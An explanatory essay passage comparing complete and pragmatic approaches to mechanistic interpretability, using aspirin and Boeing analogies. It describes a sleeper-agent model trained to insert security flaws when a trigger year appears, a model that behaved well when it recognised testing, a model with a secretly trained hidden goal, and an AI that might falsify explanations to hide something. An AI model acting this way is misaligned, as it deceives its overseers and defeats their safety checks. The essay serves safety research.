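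A customer who uses the model through a website can't see any of this, and she may not even be able to repeat a run. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A company's servers may add in a different order when they are busy. If two words are almost equally likely, the different order can change which one the model writes, even with random choice switched off.

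### Using, repairing and ruling out

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years without knowing how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. To prescribe it, doctors needed to know which doses helped and whom they harmed, and they could learn this from their patients. Similarly, a translator who uses a language model needs to know how often it makes mistakes on the kind of text she translates. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts trusting a model because of its track record with trusting it because of what an explanation of it contains. A track record is a good reason for trust as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

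Fixing aspirin's faults took more knowledge. Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, which is why aspirin can make it bleed. In the early 1990s biologists found that the body makes prostaglandins with two enzymes, which suggested that a drug blocking only one of them might relieve pain without harming the stomach. Merck's Vioxx, launched in 1999, worked this way and caused fewer stomach problems. It also caused heart attacks, and Merck withdrew it in 2004. Knowing part of the mechanism was enough to fix the known fault but not to predict the fix's other effects. Editing a language model's weights to stop it from repeating itself carries the same risk.

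Aspirin also had a rare danger that neither long use nor Vane's discovery had revealed. Children who took it for flu or chickenpox occasionally developed Reye's syndrome, which makes the brain swell and damages the liver. Around 1980, American researchers found the connection by comparing children who had the syndrome with similar children who didn't. After officials warned parents, reported cases in the United States fell from 555 in 1980 to at most 36 a year from 1987 on. Doctors still don't fully know how aspirin contributes.

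It is hard to rule out such a rare danger in advance by testing. If a model does something dangerous on a fraction p of occasions, the probability of never seeing it in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something dangerous each time it answers a question, a million tests will miss the behaviour 37 percent of the time. Testers need about 3 million tests without seeing the behaviour before they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answered a billion questions a week would still do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times a week.

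The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. No number of tests with 2023 prompts would have exposed the flaws, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a follow-up study that used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the triggered case higher more than 99 percent of the time.

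People who understand very little about a model can still detect a danger they are looking for. They would need to understand far more to show that the model contains no dangers of any kind. *A Mathematical Philosophy* likewise holds that guaranteeing something about a model may require a much more precise explanation than monitoring or steering it.

### Complete explanation or useful tools

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability disagree about which of these purposes to work towards. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 and its sparse transformers, argues for complete explanation in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from the outside to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks people who know why a safety method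 works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's.

Gao believes the field is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the sparse transformers, researchers can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although Gao acknowledges that these were new models trained to be readable. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the field has thought of, so researchers have to begin with easier ones.

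A commenter replied that AI takes in so much detail from the world that no human could hold it all in mind. Looking up the details for one question at a time doesn't solve this, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Experiments are of limited help because when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate.

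This is a strong argument against certainty, but an explanation can become more reliable without becoming complete. The commenter replied that research with this more modest aim might as well be called pragmatic.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had adopted that label a few days before Gao's post. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they report that they have stopped pursuing near-complete explanation and now judge their methods by whether they help with specific tasks. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as loss recovered, but were disappointed with the work. They had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

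Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests for bad behaviour, the model misbehaved 0 percent of the time, but it was also good at recognising when someone was testing it. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts, found the difference between the activations they produced, and used this difference as a *steering vector* for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, but it was enough to reveal misbehaviour that the existing tests had missed.

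It was enough to show that the 0 percent figure was wrong. The 8 percent figure is harder to confirm, because the steering only partly removed the awareness and changing a model's activations can have side effects. One bad answer can refute a claim that a model is safe, so tools based on partial understanding are well suited to finding problems. Gao wants complete explanations for a different task, confirming that a model is safe.

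*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging everything by tasks will crowd out understanding. Methods that look inside a model have to compete with less demanding ones that don't, so the research that wins the comparison survives, whether or not it explains anything. Nanda and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. The tasks they accept include finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, and predicting from a hypothesis how a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. Both tasks reward understanding directly, and the second involves using an explanation to make a prediction.

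Another commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. In the appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they enjoy it. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), suggests that even people who prefer to wait and see should hope someone else is doing the analysis.

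### Whether complex systems have useful parts

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that explaining a neural network part by part would work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, they point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain what they do, somebody could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation would also have to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity spread across many neurons, without first working out what each neuron does.

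*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge that the field is reductionist. Biologists explain an animal by its organs, an organ by its cells and a cell by its molecules. All of these are explanations by parts, and the best one depends on what the biologist wants to do. Meteorologists also explain storms by parts, such as fronts and air masses. Similarly, the parts of a language model could be patterns across many neurons.

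Studying only the higher levels also leaves out useful evidence. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody could discover how birds flock by studying one bird, because each bird steers by the average heading of its neighbours. But they conclude that researchers still need all of Marr's levels, since knowing how a system is built narrows down which algorithms it could be using.

The argument about unusual cases is the hardest to answer, and resembles Lillicrap and Kording's point about the rules of Go. But it applies just as much to the alternative, because a single direction for "honesty" is an extreme summary of a model with billions of weights and will leave out unusual cases too. The terabytes rule out a one-paragraph account of the whole model, but an engineer can do without one by consulting a long account one part at a time.

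Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote that a decade of research had produced almost nothing of practical use. The Sonnet 4.5 audit later that year is evidence against this claim, but the researchers used the kind of method Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

### Has understanding made models safer?

Barez and colleagues concluded that the link between understanding and safety is "largely untested". Changing a prompt often controls a model better than altering its activations does. Steering vectors that work on one set of examples often do worse on slightly different ones. AI agents that audit other models have not clearly done better with tools for reading activations than by just questioning the models.

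In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, didn't. Looking inside the network may have helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because searching the training data was one of the methods that worked. A better test would give every team the training data and only some of them the weights.

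Partial understanding can also make people overconfident. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who examine 30 percent of a model's computation and find no mechanism for deception, when it might be in the other 70 percent. They want researchers to state how much they have examined. Outside high-stakes uses, they would still let developers release a model without understanding it completely, if it meets strictly defined practical thresholds. This is sensible for a spelling checker, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can help with homework and with running a power station.

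### Understanding shared among people

A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, half of them fasteners, and no single engineer knows what they all do. Together, though, Boeing's engineers can explain the aircraft. They can divide the work because the aircraft's designers specified what each part has to do for the others. An engineer responsible for the hydraulics must know how much force the brakes need, but can leave the brake linings to somebody else.

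Shared understanding fails when a fact about one part doesn't reach the people who need it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. People at Boeing understood the change, but some of the regulator's engineers didn't know about it and were judging the risk from the old figure.

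A trained network has no specification of what each part must do for the others. Suppose 459 people each learned about 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, enough to cover all 458,752. If the model gave a strange answer, they wouldn't know which colleagues to ask, because almost any neuron can affect any later layer. Sparse training makes the right colleagues easier to find by leaving each neuron with only a few connections.

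Experts on the network would also need colleagues who understood the rest of the product. *A Mathematical Philosophy* points out that the systems people use may combine a model with search tools, other models and rules for choosing among answers, so explaining the network alone may not account for what such a system does.

### Understanding held by an AI

An AI could perhaps keep track of all 458,752 neurons. Language models already write descriptions of neurons and have translated some small networks into readable programs. But an AI's explanation of how a large model works would give a person understanding only if she could check it and use it to answer new questions without asking the AI again. The last condition matters because people easily mistake knowledge they can look up for knowledge they have.

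The explanation of the handwritten Breakout network, that it ignores the bricks and moves the paddle to where the ball will land, meets this criterion. A person can check it by removing the bricks and seeing whether the network still makes the same moves. They can also work out, though the explanation doesn't mention it, that the network would often miss if somebody changed the angle at which the ball bounces off the side walls.

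An explanation can pass such checks and still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of some small networks, far simpler than a chatbot, that learned *group operations*, such as combining two rotations of a shape. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned method in 2023. A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues found that both explanations had left something out.

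People also couldn't check everything in a large model. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of an AI's explanations, perhaps 5 percent. If ten explanations out of several hundred thousand were seriously misleading, the sample would include at least one only 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the expert would still have to notice the error. Ten honest mistakes might do little harm, but an AI that wanted to hide something would need to falsify only the explanations that mattered.

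For some purposes, people wouldn't need to understand a model if they had a proof about what it would do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used another program to verify a version of the proof completely. Mathematicians can be sure that the theorem is true, though they learn little from the list of cases about why it is true. If an AI produced a proof like this that a language model would never do a certain dangerous thing, a trustworthy program could check it, and nobody would need to know how the model worked. People would still have to understand the statement that had been proved, which would be fairly easy if the dangerous thing were outputting a particular string of characters and very hard if it were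 manipulating someone.
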